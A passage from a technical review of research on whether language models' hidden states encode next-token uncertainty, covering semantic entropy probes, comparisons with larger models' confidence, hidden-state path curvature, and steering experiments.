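4. Use the line to predict entropy in the tenth part, and compute the Pearson correlation r between predicted and actual values. Repeat until every part has served as the test set, then average the ten correlations.
5. Repeat for the other layers, and for control measurements such as the length of the hidden state.

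A correlation (r) of 1 means entropy rises exactly along a straight line with the prediction, and 0 means there is no linear relationship. The square of r is the share of the variance in entropy that a straight line accounts for. King and colleagues' correlations peak at about 0.15, so r² is about 0.02. Using curvature to predict entropy would therefore reduce the typical (root-mean-square) error by only about 1% compared with always guessing the mean. At r = 0.5, the error would fall by 13%.

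A small correlation can still be reliable. In a sample of 10,000 independent tokens, chance alone typically produces correlations of about 0.01, so a correlation of 0.15 would be strong evidence of a relationship. But it would be far too weak to make the measurement a useful gauge of uncertainty at individual tokens.

Some studies instead report R² on held-out data, defined as 1 minus the ratio of the mean squared error to the variance of the target. R² is stricter than r² because doubling every prediction, or adding 3 bits to each, leaves r unchanged but can greatly lower R². R² is negative when the predictions are worse than always guessing the mean.

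### Other targets

Researchers could test a readout against several other quantities, and success would mean something different for each.

| Target | What it requires | What a successful readout would show |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token entropy | One forward pass | Hidden states reflect how spread out the prediction is |
| Surprisal | One forward pass and the actual next token | Hidden states reflect how badly the prediction will miss |
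| Correctness | Answers marked right or wrong | Hidden states differ between right and wrong answers |
| Semantic entropy | Several sampled answers, grouped by meaning | Hidden states reflect how much those answers would disagree |
| Divergence from a larger model | A second model | Hidden states reflect how far the prediction is from a better one |
| A larger model's entropy | A second model | Hidden states reflect whether a better model would be sure |

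Surprisal depends on which token happens to come next. For the distribution (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1), surprisal has a standard deviation of 1.29 bits, nearly as large as its mean of 1.36. Even a perfect readout could not remove this variation, so entropy is the less noisy target. However, if a readout predicted surprisal better than entropy does, the theorem of Gollakota and colleagues implies that the model would be miscalibrated on inputs the readout can identify.

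The determinism objection does not apply to correctness, because whether an answer is right depends on the world as well as on the model. One probe in *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses the hidden state immediately after a question, before the model has written anything, to predict whether the model will answer correctly.

Liang and colleagues measured how much hidden states improve predictions of correctness based on a model's output. They trained one probe on features of 20 sampled answers, a second with token probabilities added, and a third with hidden states added as well. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding hidden states raised the AUROC from 0.884 to 0.908 on TriviaQA and from 0.929 to 0.965 on PopQA, two sets of factual questions. The gains were below 0.01 for the base version of Qwen and for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In the Qwen instruct model, hidden states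 helped most with confident errors, which entropy misses.

Divergence compares two whole distributions, so it captures differences that don't affect entropy. If a small model splits its probability evenly between "Sweden" and "Finland", and a larger model splits it evenly between "Norway" and "Denmark", their entropies are equal even though their predictions don't overlap. Ahdritz and colleagues tried the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure of mismatch, but found that the larger model's entropy was good enough for their purpose.

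### Semantic entropy probes

Computing semantic entropy takes about ten sampled answers per question. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, tested whether a linear probe could estimate it from a single hidden state. For each question, they stored the hidden states from one greedy answer, sampled ten more answers at temperature 1, and computed the semantic entropy of those samples. They split the questions into high-entropy and low-entropy groups, using the threshold that minimized the variation within each group, and trained the probe to predict a question's group. Training the probe this way doesn't require knowing the correct answers to the questions.

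The study covered four question-answering datasets and five models with 3.8 to 70 billion parameters, from the Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Phi-3 families. With short answers, the probes reached an AUROC between 0.7 and 0.95, generally rising in later layers. They did only slightly worse when applied to the last token of the question, before the model had begun to answer. The model's weights and the question determine the exact semantic entropy, but computing it takes many further forward passes and a comparison of the resulting answers. A linear probe does neither, so the result is much less trivial than predicting next-token entropy from the last hidden state.

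The probe's success may come partly from recognising the type of question. Some of its highest scores were for Llama-2-7B on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, where even probes on early layers did very well. Many BioASQ questions ask for a yes or a no, which limits how much the answers can differ, and Kossen and colleagues suspect that the probe mainly recognised these questions. They also gave Llama-2-7B a passage containing the answer to each TriviaQA question, which raised its accuracy from 26% to 78% and lowered its average semantic entropy from 1.84 to 0.50. The probe's estimates fell too, although it had never seen questions with passages in training, which suggests that it doesn't rely only on question type.

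Kossen and colleagues also used semantic entropy probes to detect wrong answers, and compared them with probes trained directly on correctness. The two did about equally well on familiar tasks, but on tasks absent from the training data, the semantic entropy probes' AUROC was 2 to 11 points higher on average, depending on the model. One explanation is that semantic entropy is a property of the model, while a correctness probe may learn which topics are hard in a particular dataset. Computing semantic entropy from samples still worked better than using the probes, but took roughly ten times as much computation. *SEReDeEP* (2025) later applied the same kind of probe to models that answer from retrieved documents.

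### A larger model's confidence

A readout of a small model's hidden states cannot recover a larger model's entropy by repeating the small model's last step. In the 2024 study described earlier, Ahdritz and colleagues chose the larger model's entropy as the target to separate missing knowledge from variety in the text. The numbers are dated because they come from models released in 2023, but the design is still instructive.

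The entropies of small and large models are strongly correlated, so a probe could score well by estimating the small model's entropy alone. To prevent this, Ahdritz and colleagues kept only tokens on which the small model's entropy fell in a narrow band, usually 2 to 3 bits. They labelled a token "epistemic" if the large model's entropy was below 0.2 bits and "aleatoric-like" if it was within 0.1 bits of the small model's, and dropped the tokens in between. They also balanced the two classes separately for each preceding token, so that a probe could not predict the label from that token alone. For the LLaMA models, the main text came from Wikipedia articles created after the models' training data ended, so that the large model would not be confident just because it had memorised a passage.

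Linear probes on a middle layer of the small model, trained only on Wikipedia, gave these AUROC values:

| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Code | European Parliament | Stack Exchange |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.76 | 0.80 |

The best threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54 to 0.59 on Wikipedia. A probe on the token's starting vector, before any layer, scored 0.54 for LLaMA 7B and 65B, so the signal comes from the network's processing of the context. The probes also worked on other kinds of text, though clearly less well on code, especially for Pythia. The signal remained after post-training, with a linear probe scoring 0.90 for the chat version of Llama 2 7B paired with a 70B model.

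These figures come from an easier task than a user would face. Without the gap between the two classes, the AUROC for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell to between 0.80 and 0.83. Ahdritz and colleagues also trained probes to predict the large model's entropy as a number, on tokens in their natural proportions. The linear probe's mean squared error was 0.37, barely better than the 0.39 from using the small model's entropy as the prediction. A probe with one hidden layer got 0.29, but it found only 14% of the tokens on which the large model had less than 1 bit of entropy. They also tried to check the approach on questions known to have either one answer or many, but could not build a varied enough set.

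Their other method needs neither training nor a large model at prediction time. It takes the small model's leading candidates for the next token and, for each one, builds a new input from the prompt, the candidate, a document separator and the prompt again. The model then predicts the next token, and the lowest entropy across these inputs is the score. A model that lacks a fact should copy the candidate, while a model that expects many continuations should still spread its probability across many tokens. A small transformer trained on artificial questions of both kinds behaved this way.

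The method was weaker on real text. Its AUROC was 0.71 with LLaMA 7B and 30B, compared with 0.56 for the small model's entropy. With LLaMA 30B and 65B, its AUROC was 0.61. The method failed on Pythia, which tended to repeat whatever was in the context. The separator may partly explain this failure, since removing it from the LLaMA inputs cut the AUROC to 0.56.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues returned to the problem in November 2026 with a more demanding target. They used the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a larger reference model to the smaller models, at all kinds of tokens, and predicted its value instead of a class. They compared three predictors: one small model's entropy, a linear probe adapted from Ahdritz and colleagues, and the disagreement among two or three separately trained models of similar size. For the largest models they tested in each family, the held-out R² was:

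| Family | Disagreement | Entropy | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.351 | 0.265 | 0.100 |
| DataDecide | 0.273 | 0.127 | −0.083 |
| Qwen | 0.536 | 0.096 | −1.349 |
| Delphi | 0.347 | 0.116 | −1.591 |

Entropy explains between 10% and 27% of the variance in this proxy for missing knowledge, so at a given token it mostly measures something else. Disagreement between models is a better predictor in these families, although it cannot detect errors that all the models share. Entropy was the better predictor in a set of small character-level models.

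The probe's failure is weaker evidence than it appears from the negative numbers. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues fitted it on only 1,152 positions, fewer than the number of components in many of the hidden states, whereas Ahdritz and colleagues used about 18.5 million tokens of Wikipedia. The earlier probes also only had to sort hand-picked tokens into two well-separated classes, which does not require estimating any value accurately.

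## Curvature of the hidden-state path as a predictor of entropy

As a language model processes a text, its hidden states at successive tokens form a path. King and colleagues (ICML 2026) found that next-token entropy tends to be higher where the path has just bent more sharply. The idea comes from research on vision.

### The temporal straightening hypothesis

Animals need to predict what they will see next, for example to catch prey. The brightness of individual points in an image changes in ways that are hard to extrapolate. According to the temporal straightening hypothesis, the visual system re-encodes images so that its successive states lie closer to a straight line. It could then estimate the next state by repeating the last step:

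predicted x(k+1) = x(k) + (x(k) − x(k−1)).

In *Primary visual cortex straightens natural video trajectories*, Hénaff, Bai and colleagues (2021) tested the hypothesis in anaesthetised macaques. They showed frames from short video clips in random order, recorded up to a few dozen neurons at a time in the first visual area of the cortex, and put the responses back in the order of the video. The path of neural responses was straighter than one with the same curvature as the raw pixels, by a median of 9.9° across 127 combinations of clip and neural population, though the effect was statistically significant in only 23 of them. For artificial clips that faded from the first frame to the last, the neural path was more curved, by a median of 24.4°. This difference fits the idea that the cortex is adapted to sequences that occur in nature.

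Language models are trained on prediction, so they might show the same effect. Hosseini and Fedorenko (2023), in *Large language models implicitly learn to straighten neural sentence trajectories*, proposed that a model may predict its next hidden state and then convert that state into a word. If so, training should straighten the hidden-state path.

### Calculating curvature

Let x(k) be the hidden state at token k after some layer. The step from one token to the next is the difference vector

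v(k) = x(k+1) − x(k),

and the curvature is the angle between two successive steps:

c(k) = arccos( v(k) · v(k+1) / (|v(k)| |v(k+1)|) ).

An angle of 0° means the path goes straight, 90° is a right-angled turn, and 180° is a complete reversal. The lengths of the steps don't affect the angle.

Hosseini and Fedorenko averaged these angles over a whole sentence. King and colleagues needed a value for each token, so they averaged the last three angles and called the result contextual curvature:

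C(k) = (c(k−4) + c(k−3) + c(k−2)) / 3.

The angle c(k−2) involves the states x(k−2), x(k−1) and x(k), so contextual curvature depends on the current token and the four before it, and not on any later token.

Suppose hidden states had only two dimensions and five successive tokens had the states (0, 0), (1, 0), (2, 1), (2, 2) and (1, 2). The steps between them are (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). The path turns by 45°, 45° and 90°, so the contextual curvature at the fifth token is 60°.

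Real hidden states turn much more sharply than this. When Hosseini and Fedorenko built paths from independent random points in 1,600 dimensions, as many as GPT-2 XL has, the average angle was 120°. Unrelated neighbouring states give this average because the end of one step is the start of the next. If each point has a variance of σ², the dot product of two successive steps averages −σ² and the squared length of each step averages 2σ², so the cosine of the angle is about −1/2.

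### Straightening in language models

Hosseini and Fedorenko ran 8,408 English sentences of 6 to 19 words through GPT-2 XL. The average curvature started at about 120° in the first layer and fell to roughly 110° in the middle layers. In the later layers it stayed level for some sentences and rose for others, possibly because the model has to turn its hidden states back into words. Curvature did not fall this way in an untrained copy of the model.

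Curvature fell more in larger models, across five models of the GPT-2 family with 82 million to 1.6 billion parameters. The fall also depended on the amount of training data. A 12-layer GPT-2 trained on 1 million words hardly straightened its paths, while versions trained on 10 million and 100 million words straightened them progressively more. A version trained on 1 billion words straightened them no further, relative to its first layer. In another experiment, GPT-2 XL received the first three tokens of a sentence and wrote the next seven. Its continuations followed straighter paths than the human ones.

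Sentences with higher average curvature also had higher average surprisal, and the correlation peaked around layer 20. The surprisal values came from counts of three-word sequences in a large collection of text, not from GPT-2 XL, so the result connects curvature to how unusual the wording is. It does not show that curvature follows the model's own uncertainty from token to token, which King and colleagues set out to test.

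"Straight" is relative here, since a path that turns by 110° at each token partly doubles back on itself. If all steps have length s, extrapolating by repeating the last step misses the next state by 2s × sin(θ/2), where θ is the angle of the turn. At 110° the miss is 1.64s. Predicting no movement misses by only s, so extrapolation does better only when turns are below 60°, far smaller than those in GPT-2 XL's full hidden states.

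The hypothesis could still hold for part of the hidden state. *Priors in Time* (2025) describes a method that separates the predictable part of each token's hidden state from the new part, and reports that the predictable parts form smooth paths. A model might extrapolate within a few smooth dimensions even though the path as a whole is jagged.

Hosseini and Fedorenko offer two explanations for their results. Learning to predict tokens may lead a model to predict its next state, which would favour straight paths directly. Alternatively, slowly changing information, such as the topic of a passage, may help prediction, which would straighten the path as a side effect. They suggest training models on artificial data in which the useful context varies in length. If straightening appeared only when the useful context was long, the second explanation would be better.

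A formula in Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), *The human language processing system straightens natural speech*, shows how far slow change could go. They consider a random process in which each state is a fraction φ of the previous state plus fresh noise, and derive the average angle:

θ = arccos((φ − 1) / 2).

The angle is 120° when φ = 0 and the states are independent. It falls to 110° at a φ of about 0.32 and approaches 90° as φ approaches 1. This process has no direction of travel, and the best forecast of its next state is a scaled-down copy of the present one. A modest amount of carry-over between neighbouring states could therefore produce a fall as large as the one Hosseini and Fedorenko measured in GPT-2 XL. Xu and colleagues used the formula to estimate curvature from brain scans of people listening to stories, and found it about 3° lower in the prefrontal cortex than in the auditory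 cortex.

### Curvature and entropy at individual tokens

King and colleagues applied the regression test from the previous section to GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, using two sets of text. The first was LAMBADA, which contains story passages whose last word people can guess only if they have read the whole passage. The second was 5,815 separate sentences of 10 to 30 tokens.

In GPT-2 XL, average curvature was lowest near layer 23 of 48, and the correlation between contextual curvature and entropy peaked at a similar depth, at about 0.15. Pythia-2.8B showed the same pattern. Averaging over more than three angles didn't help, and windows of five or more made the prediction worse, so the signal comes from the last few tokens.

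As controls, King and colleagues measured the average lengths of the recent hidden states and of the recent steps. Both had weaker links with entropy than curvature did, or links that appeared only in later layers. To control for token frequency, they estimated how common each token is by averaging the model's predictions over 1,000 sequences it had generated. They then measured how much curvature adds at each layer by comparing a regression on frequency alone with one that also included curvature. The peak of 0.15 comes from curvature alone, so it includes whatever curvature shares with frequency.

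A correlation of this size is too weak to gauge uncertainty at individual tokens, but averages over many tokens are more informative. If curvature and entropy were both normally distributed, the tenth of tokens with the highest curvature would have a mean entropy about half a standard deviation above that of the tenth with the lowest. King and colleagues did not expect a strong correlation, because curvature reduces a very large vector space to one number and entropy depends on many other things encoded in that space.

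A third factor could also easily produce a correlation this small. If it correlated at 0.39 with both curvature and entropy, they would correlate at 0.15 even if neither affected the other. Position in the sentence is one candidate. *Linguistic boundaries emerge from pressure-constrained processing dynamics* (2026) reports that the path of hidden states is straightest at the last word of a sentence, while surprisal peaks on the next word. Next-token entropy is the expected surprisal of the next token, so entropy is probably high where the path is straightest, the reverse of the overall pattern. The study measured surprisal, not entropy, so this evidence is indirect, but it suggests that the relationship between curvature and entropy differs between the middle of a sentence and its end.

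The link between curvature and entropy develops during training. King and colleagues examined six checkpoints of Pythia-2.8B, from the untrained network to 70% of the way through a 300-billion-token training run. At the first three checkpoints, curvature was high in every layer and only weakly related to entropy. By the fourth, at 0.7% of training, curvature had dropped in the early and middle layers and its correlation with entropy had risen sharply. The previous checkpoint was at 0.07%, so the change began between about 210 million and 2.1 billion tokens.

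This timing shows that the architecture alone does not create the link. It is weaker evidence that straightening causes confident predictions, because a language model acquires many abilities in the same early period. An untrained model also gives nearly the same flat distribution at every position, so there is very little variation in entropy for any measurement to predict.

### Changing the path at one token

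For the perturbation test outlined in the previous section, King and colleagues used tokens from LAMBADA and changed their hidden states at layer 21 of GPT-2 XL or layer 11 of Pythia-2.8B. After 300 perturbations of the same token, they computed the correlation between the changes in contextual curvature and the changes in entropy, and they averaged these correlations over tokens. All the added vectors at a given token had the same length, and five families of perturbation differed only in the directions they allowed:

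| Family | Directions of the added vector | Did entropy follow curvature? |
|---|---|---|
| Full space | Any direction | Not reliably |
| Random subspace | A randomly chosen plane | Not reliably |
| Activation subspace | The two directions in which hidden states vary most across the data | Not reliably |
| Trajectory subspace | The two main directions of the steps so far in the same text | Yes |
| Planar subspace | The plane of the two most recent steps | Yes, most strongly |

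Using five or ten dimensions instead of two gave similar results for the three subspaces in the middle of the table. In the last two families, perturbations that sharpened the turn tended to raise entropy, and those that straightened the path tended to lower it. The ranking of tokens in the output distribution stayed largely the same, so these perturbations mostly changed how concentrated the distribution was.

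King and colleagues conclude that entropy depends on curvature along the path and not on curvature changes in other directions, but the geometry of the experiment explains part of this contrast. Moving x(k) changes only the last of the three angles. Because the added vector has a fixed length, the new angle depends only on how much of that vector lies in the plane of the last two steps. A random direction in 1,600 dimensions lies almost entirely outside that plane. For a path with equal steps and a turn of 110°, a typical full-space perturbation changes the angle by about half a degree, while a planar one can change it by up to 11.5°.

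Almost all of a full-space perturbation's effect on entropy therefore comes from directions that leave curvature unchanged. The correlation would be close to zero even if curvature had a real effect, as it would for a property tied to any other single direction. In a random plane, the changes in curvature and entropy may have the same sign at one token and opposite signs at the next, so that the relationship cancels out in the average. King and colleagues reweighted the perturbations to make the sizes of the curvature changes comparable across families. This correction is sensible, but it can't remove the entropy changes that come from the other 1,598 dimensions. They also describe misaligned perturbations as having no effect, but the measurement shows only that any effect on entropy did not correlate with the change in curvature.

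The positive result in the planar family is more informative, because the geometry does not require entropy to rise when a perturbation within that plane sharpens the turn, or to fall when one straightens it.

When a path has turns of about 110°, sharpening the last one amounts to adding some of the hidden state from two tokens back and removing some of the two most recent states. The rise in entropy might therefore come from outdated information in the hidden state rather than from the path's shape. Mixing in states from other earlier tokens would test this, since it would make the information equally outdated without bending the path in the same way.

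The result also depends on the layer. The perturbations had negligible effects in early layers, and in the late layers of Pythia-2.8B the effect reversed, with planar perturbations that increased curvature lowering entropy. Those perturbations also scrambled the order of the tokens, and King and colleagues argue that they disrupted the prediction instead of adjusting its confidence. That is a good reason to give the reversal little weight, but the causal claim is still limited to the middle layers.

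### Training models to follow straighter paths

In a third line of work, King and colleagues trained small models with an added term in the loss:

total loss = cross-entropy + λ × average curvature.

The added term applied at layers 7 and 8 of a 12-layer model with the GPT-2 Small architecture, and λ rose gradually from 0 to 0.01. All models trained on 100 million tokens from books and Wikipedia, and each run stopped at its best validation loss. The "untangled" models used the term to penalize curvature, the "tangled" models reversed its sign to reward curvature, and the baseline models omitted it. There were three runs of each kind, with different random seeds.

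As intended, the term made the paths straighter in the untangled models and more curved in the tangled ones. Validation loss was similar in all three conditions. The untangled models had lower entropy than the baseline on all three evaluation sets, and the tangled models had higher entropy on two of the three. All of these shifts were small. Applying the term at other layers consistently worsened validation loss.

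King and colleagues report entropy only for the evaluation sentences whose curvature had gone down in the untangled models and up in the tangled ones, to study sentences on which the training had worked. This selection makes the result hard to interpret as an effect of training. Two models trained with different seeds will differ by chance in both curvature and entropy on any given sentence. If the two quantities tend to move together, picking sentences with lower curvature also picks sentences with lower entropy, even if the penalty had no effect on entropy. Selecting sentences in the same way from two baseline models would show how large this bias is, and averaging over all sentences would avoid it.

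If the reduction in entropy is real, whether it is an improvement depends on calibration. When entropy falls and log loss stays the same, the calibration gap (entropy minus log loss) falls by the same amount. That would help an underconfident model and harm one that was already calibrated or overconfident. We can't simply subtract the reported figures to find this gap, because the validation loss covers all the text and the entropy figures cover only the selected sentences.

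King and colleagues suggest that entropy could change without affecting the loss because cross-entropy mainly constrains the probability of the token that actually comes next, leaving the model some freedom in how it distributes the remaining probability. Over many texts this freedom is limited, since each plausible alternative is sometimes the actual next token. But small errors barely raise the loss. In the earlier example, token A follows a context 70% of the time and token B 30%. A model that gives A a probability of 0.72 instead of 0.70 lowers its entropy by 0.018 nats, while its average loss rises by only 0.001. A slight increase in overconfidence would therefore look much like the reported result, with lower entropy and no visible change in the loss. King and colleagues treat the effect on calibration as an open question.

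Other researchers have used a similar penalty for a different purpose. *Semantic Tube Prediction* (2026) assumes that, apart from noise, the path of hidden states is locally straight almost everywhere. Its penalty is

1 − cos(h(r) − h(s), h(t) − h(r)),

where s, r and t are randomly chosen positions in order, which need not be neighbours. According to *Semantic Step Prediction* (2026), fine-tuning with this penalty on one-sixteenth of the data gave results comparable to ordinary fine-tuning on all of it. This suggests that straighter paths can help a model learn. It doesn't bear on whether they make the model's confidence more accurate.

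### Evidence from other models and tasks

No direct replication of the entropy results seems to have appeared since April 2026. The closest related work is *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models* (Hosseini, Li and colleagues, 2026), which studied the base version of Gemma-2-27B, a model about ten times the size of Pythia-2.8B. This work is not fully independent, since Hosseini also co-wrote the two main studies in this section.

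In one task, 36 common words were assigned to the points of a six-by-six grid, and the model was given random walks from word to neighbouring word. With more context, the model gave higher logits to valid neighbours, and its paths became straighter in layers 15 to 25. Across five context lengths, straightness had a correlation of 0.87 with the difference in logits between valid and invalid words. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the correlation uses only five averages, and measures that all rise with context will correlate strongly almost regardless of the cause.

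The pattern did not hold when the model answered questions from examples, such as naming the capital of a country. As the number of examples grew, the path became straighter over the repeated formatting between question and answer. Its straightness over the answer itself didn't change, although the analysis included only correct answers. In a set of riddles, the path over the answer became less straight as examples accumulated. Hosseini and colleagues did not measure entropy, but their results suggest that curvature may be least useful at answer tokens, where a user would most want to know how confident the model is.

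In *Trajectory Dynamics in Language Model Hidden States Predict Human Processing Costs*, Barenholtz (2026) tested extrapolation more directly, mainly with the smallest GPT-2. At each word he fitted a straight line to the three previous hidden states at layer 6, extended it by one step, and measured the distance to the actual state. This extrapolation error correlated only 0.044 with the word's surprisal, and 0.046 and 0.047 in Pythia models with 160 and 410 million parameters. The error did help predict how long people took to read each word, beyond what surprisal predicts.

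These correlations do not contradict those of King and colleagues. Barenholtz compared the size of a jump with the surprisal of the word that caused it, while King and colleagues compared the curvature of the path up to a token with the uncertainty about the next one. Barenholtz's distance measure also depends on the lengths of the steps, while curvature does not.

Barenholtz also measured whether the path keeps its direction. He took the absolute cosine between the fitted line and the step to the current word, then did the same for later steps. At layer 6 the cosine was 0.44 for the current step and 0.10 for the next, compared with 0.029 for random vectors. He concluded that hidden states have some continuity from word to word but no lasting direction, and that the model computes each prediction afresh from the full context instead of following the path.

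The value of 0.44 is weaker evidence of continuity than it appears. The fitted line and the current step both depend on the previous word's hidden state, with opposite signs, so independent states would give a cosine of −0.5, or 0.5 in absolute value. The next step shares no state with the line, so its cosine would be close to zero. The measured values are close to this pattern, which supports Barenholtz's view that direction doesn't persist in the middle of the network. In the last layer the value stayed at 0.54 for up to three further steps, but an absolute cosine can't show whether those steps went forwards or backwards.

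The planar perturbations are more direct evidence on whether a model uses the path, but they come from two models that are small by current standards. The training experiments used an even smaller model. King and colleagues say the relationship between curvature and entropy is untested in larger models and other architectures. They add that curvature does not measure how many dimensions a path occupies or whether nearby paths lead to similar predictions.

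## Other internal signals of entropy and whether the model uses them

Curvature is only loosely related to entropy, but methods that use the whole hidden state can find clearer signals of entropy. In one 70-billion-parameter model, when hidden states are grouped by entropy, the groups lie in order along a smooth curve. As with curvature, only an intervention can show whether the model uses such a signal.

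### Decoding without use

Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, explain how a linear probe can decode a quantity well and still point in a direction that the model doesn't use. For each principal component of the hidden states (a set of uncorrelated directions), the probe's weight is

w = covariance with the target / (variance along the direction + λ/n),

where n is the number of examples and λ is a penalty on large weights. Ordinary least squares has no penalty, so λ = 0. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the target, while another has a variance of only 0.0001 and a chance covariance of 0.001. Their weights are 0.5 and 10, so the probe points almost entirely along the direction that hardly varies. With λ/n = 0.1, the weights become 0.45 and 0.01.

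Emneby and colleagues tested this on Llama-2-7B with prompts that ended "was born in 19". They fitted probes for a person's birth year to the hidden state at layer 8, replaced the component along each probe's direction with the value from another person, and checked whether the predicted decade moved towards that person's. The unpenalized probe decoded birth year most accurately, at least on the data used to fit it, but swapping along its direction left a root-mean-square error of 3.7 decades from the target, the same as with no intervention. The best penalized probe reduced the error to 2.7 decades, and a direction trained directly on the results of such swaps reduced it to 2.5.

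A failed intervention can therefore mean that researchers picked a poor direction, even if the model does use the quantity.

### Removing an entropy axis

Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Geometric Scaling of Bayesian Inference in LLMs*, applied this kind of test to entropy. They studied value vectors, which attention blocks mix to bring in information from other positions. In each model, they found the axis along which the last layer's value vectors vary most, and correlated each prompt's position on it with next-token entropy. On 75 prompts from mixed subjects, the rank correlation was 0.32 in Pythia-410M, 0.34 in Phi-2 and 0.59 in Llama-3.2-1B, ignoring the sign, which is arbitrary for such an axis. On mathematics prompts, it was 0.14, 0.16 and 0.51. In samples of this size, correlations of 0.14 or 0.16 could easily arise by chance.

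To test whether a model uses the axis, Agarwal and colleagues gave Pythia-410M short lists of labelled examples, such as "happy is positive", followed by a new word. They could calculate how uncertain an ideal reasoner would be about the new label. They estimated an axis u at each of five layers and deleted each value vector's component along it:

new v = v − (v · u) u.

Deleting the axis reduced its correlation with entropy from 0.27 to 0.07, but a large fall was expected because the intervention removes the component being correlated. The more informative result is that the match between the model's entropy and the ideal value changed by less than 1%. Deleting random axes even improved the match. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the axis reflects the model's inference but is not essential to it.

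The conclusion is reasonable for this axis, but the axis correlated only weakly with entropy, and other directions may carry the information the model needs. Pythia-410M also did the task poorly. Its entropy was off by an average of 0.44 bits before any intervention, so there may have been little calibrated behaviour to disrupt.

### Low entropy on a model's own text

In *From Simulation to Enaction*, Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026) looked for signals that control entropy in a much larger model, Llama-3.1-70B. They started from the observation that post-trained models have three to four times lower entropy on text they generated themselves than on other text. In one comparison, the median was 0.02 nats on a model's own text and 1.74 nats on other text. These medians differ by far more than a factor of four, probably because the model is almost certain at most positions in its own text and uncertain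 at a few, which raise the average without moving the median.

Asvin G. and Lindsey compared models of different families, sizes and training stages, using the same 20 open-ended questions, such as "How do vaccines work?". The gap appeared across families and sizes, not only in the 70-billion-parameter model. Supervised fine-tuning (instruction tuning on written responses) and direct preference optimization (a common form of preference tuning), two early stages of post-training, were enough to produce some of it. This is surprising because neither stage requires the model to train on text it has just generated. The reduction in entropy was concentrated in the assistant's turn and was strongest when the model played its default assistant character.

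The study describes the gap as implicit recognition of the model's own text. The entropy shows only that the model's predictions are sharper on that text. The model might be responding to its usual style, to the assistant character, or to a run of tokens to which it had assigned high probability.

### The effect of a surprising token

A controlled experiment isolated the role of surprise. Asvin G. and Lindsey fixed a context and recorded the entropy H of the model's next-token distribution. They then appended one token with surprisal S and recorded the entropy H′ of the following distribution. For each context they repeated this with tokens from 20 ranks of the distribution, from the most likely token to much less likely ones. The relative change in entropy was roughly linear:

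(H′ − H) / H ≈ a × (S − H) / H + β.

The difference S − H measures how much more surprising the token was than expected. The experiment used 20 chat prompts with the instruct model and 50 web passages with both the instruct and base models. The sensitivity a was similar in all three conditions. The constant β was close to zero for web text in both models, but strongly negative in chat. So after a token that is exactly as surprising as expected, entropy stays about the same on web text but falls in chat.

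The formula also predicts how entropy changes as a base model generates text. At temperature 1, S equals H on average, so entropy should stay level. At lower temperatures the decoder picks less surprising tokens, so entropy should fall. Both predictions held when the base model continued web passages. The level entropy at temperature 1 seems to conflict with the rise that Cao and colleagues found in long generations from base models, but Asvin G. and Lindsey used only 20 continuations per temperature, too few to rule out a slow rise.

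Low surprise can't fully explain low entropy on a model's own text, because β lowers entropy in chat even when tokens aren't unusually predictable. Asvin G. and Lindsey suggest, but have not established, that the two effects reinforce each other. In their account, post-training makes the model more confident in the assistant's turn, so its tokens become less surprising, which further sharpens the next prediction.

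### Entropy curves in the hidden states

To find out how the model represents these quantities, Asvin G. and Lindsey sorted hidden states by the entropy of the resulting next-token distribution, divided them into bins, and averaged each bin to get a centroid. At layer 21 of 80, the centroids formed an ordered curve from low to high entropy. The same was true for seven other quantities, including the surprisal of the token the model had just read.

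They then compared the directions of the centroids, measured from their common mean, in three conditions: the base model on web text, the instruct model on the same web text, and the instruct model on its own answers in chat. For seven of the eight quantities, the two models had similar directions on web text, with cosines between 0.33 and 0.74. But the cosines between the base model on web text and the instruct model on its own answers ranged from −0.06 to −0.38, so those directions were nearly perpendicular to weakly opposed. The curves mostly kept their shape despite the change in direction.

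Post-training alone doesn't explain this rotation, because the same instruct model kept the base model's directions on web text. The cause must lie in the context. It could be the chat format or the fact that the model generated the text, but these comparisons don't separate the two. An entropy probe fitted on web text may therefore fail on a chat assistant's answers, or even rank them in the wrong order.

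### Steering along the curves

If the model uses its entropy curve, moving a hidden state along the curve should change the entropy of the output. Asvin G. and Lindsey tested this by steering, which means adding a vector to the hidden state during the calculation:

new h = h + f × (target centroid − mean of the centroids),

where f sets the strength. They steered along the instruct model's chat curve for entropy and, in a separate experiment, along the curves for the surprisal of the incoming token.

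| | Entropy curve | Surprise curve |
|---|---|---|
| Layers steered | 4 to 20 | 0 to 39 |
| Strength f | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| Contexts | 8 chat, 8 web text | 10 at each level of starting entropy |
| Effect on output entropy | Moved by 0.04 nats in chat and 0.06 on web text | Moved by roughly as much as the target surprisal |

The entropy targets ranged from 0 to 0.93 nats. If output entropy matched the target exactly, plotting output entropy against the target would give a slope of 1. The actual slopes were 0.011 in chat and 0.035 on web text. By contrast, steering towards high surprise raised output entropy and steering towards low surprise reduced it, whether the surprise centroids came from the base model or the instruct model.

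The model seems to adjust its confidence partly in response to how surprising the last token was, and the entropy curve seems to be mostly a by-product. The problem that Emneby and colleagues identified probably doesn't explain the failed entropy steering. Differences between centroids follow the covariance between hidden states and entropy, as a probe with a very large penalty does, so directions that hardly vary don't dominate them. This doesn't fully rule out the problem, because the probes in that study worked best with a moderate penalty and got worse with larger ones.

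A more serious limitation is that the entropy steering stopped at layer 20, a quarter of the way through the network, so it could have missed a signal that the model uses later. The surprise steering continued to layer 39. The result for web text is also weaker than the one for chat, because the experiment steered along the chat curve, and the model's entropy curve on web text points in a different direction. Asvin G. and Lindsey also don't know how the surprise signal changes output entropy.

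### Choosing a topic before the first token

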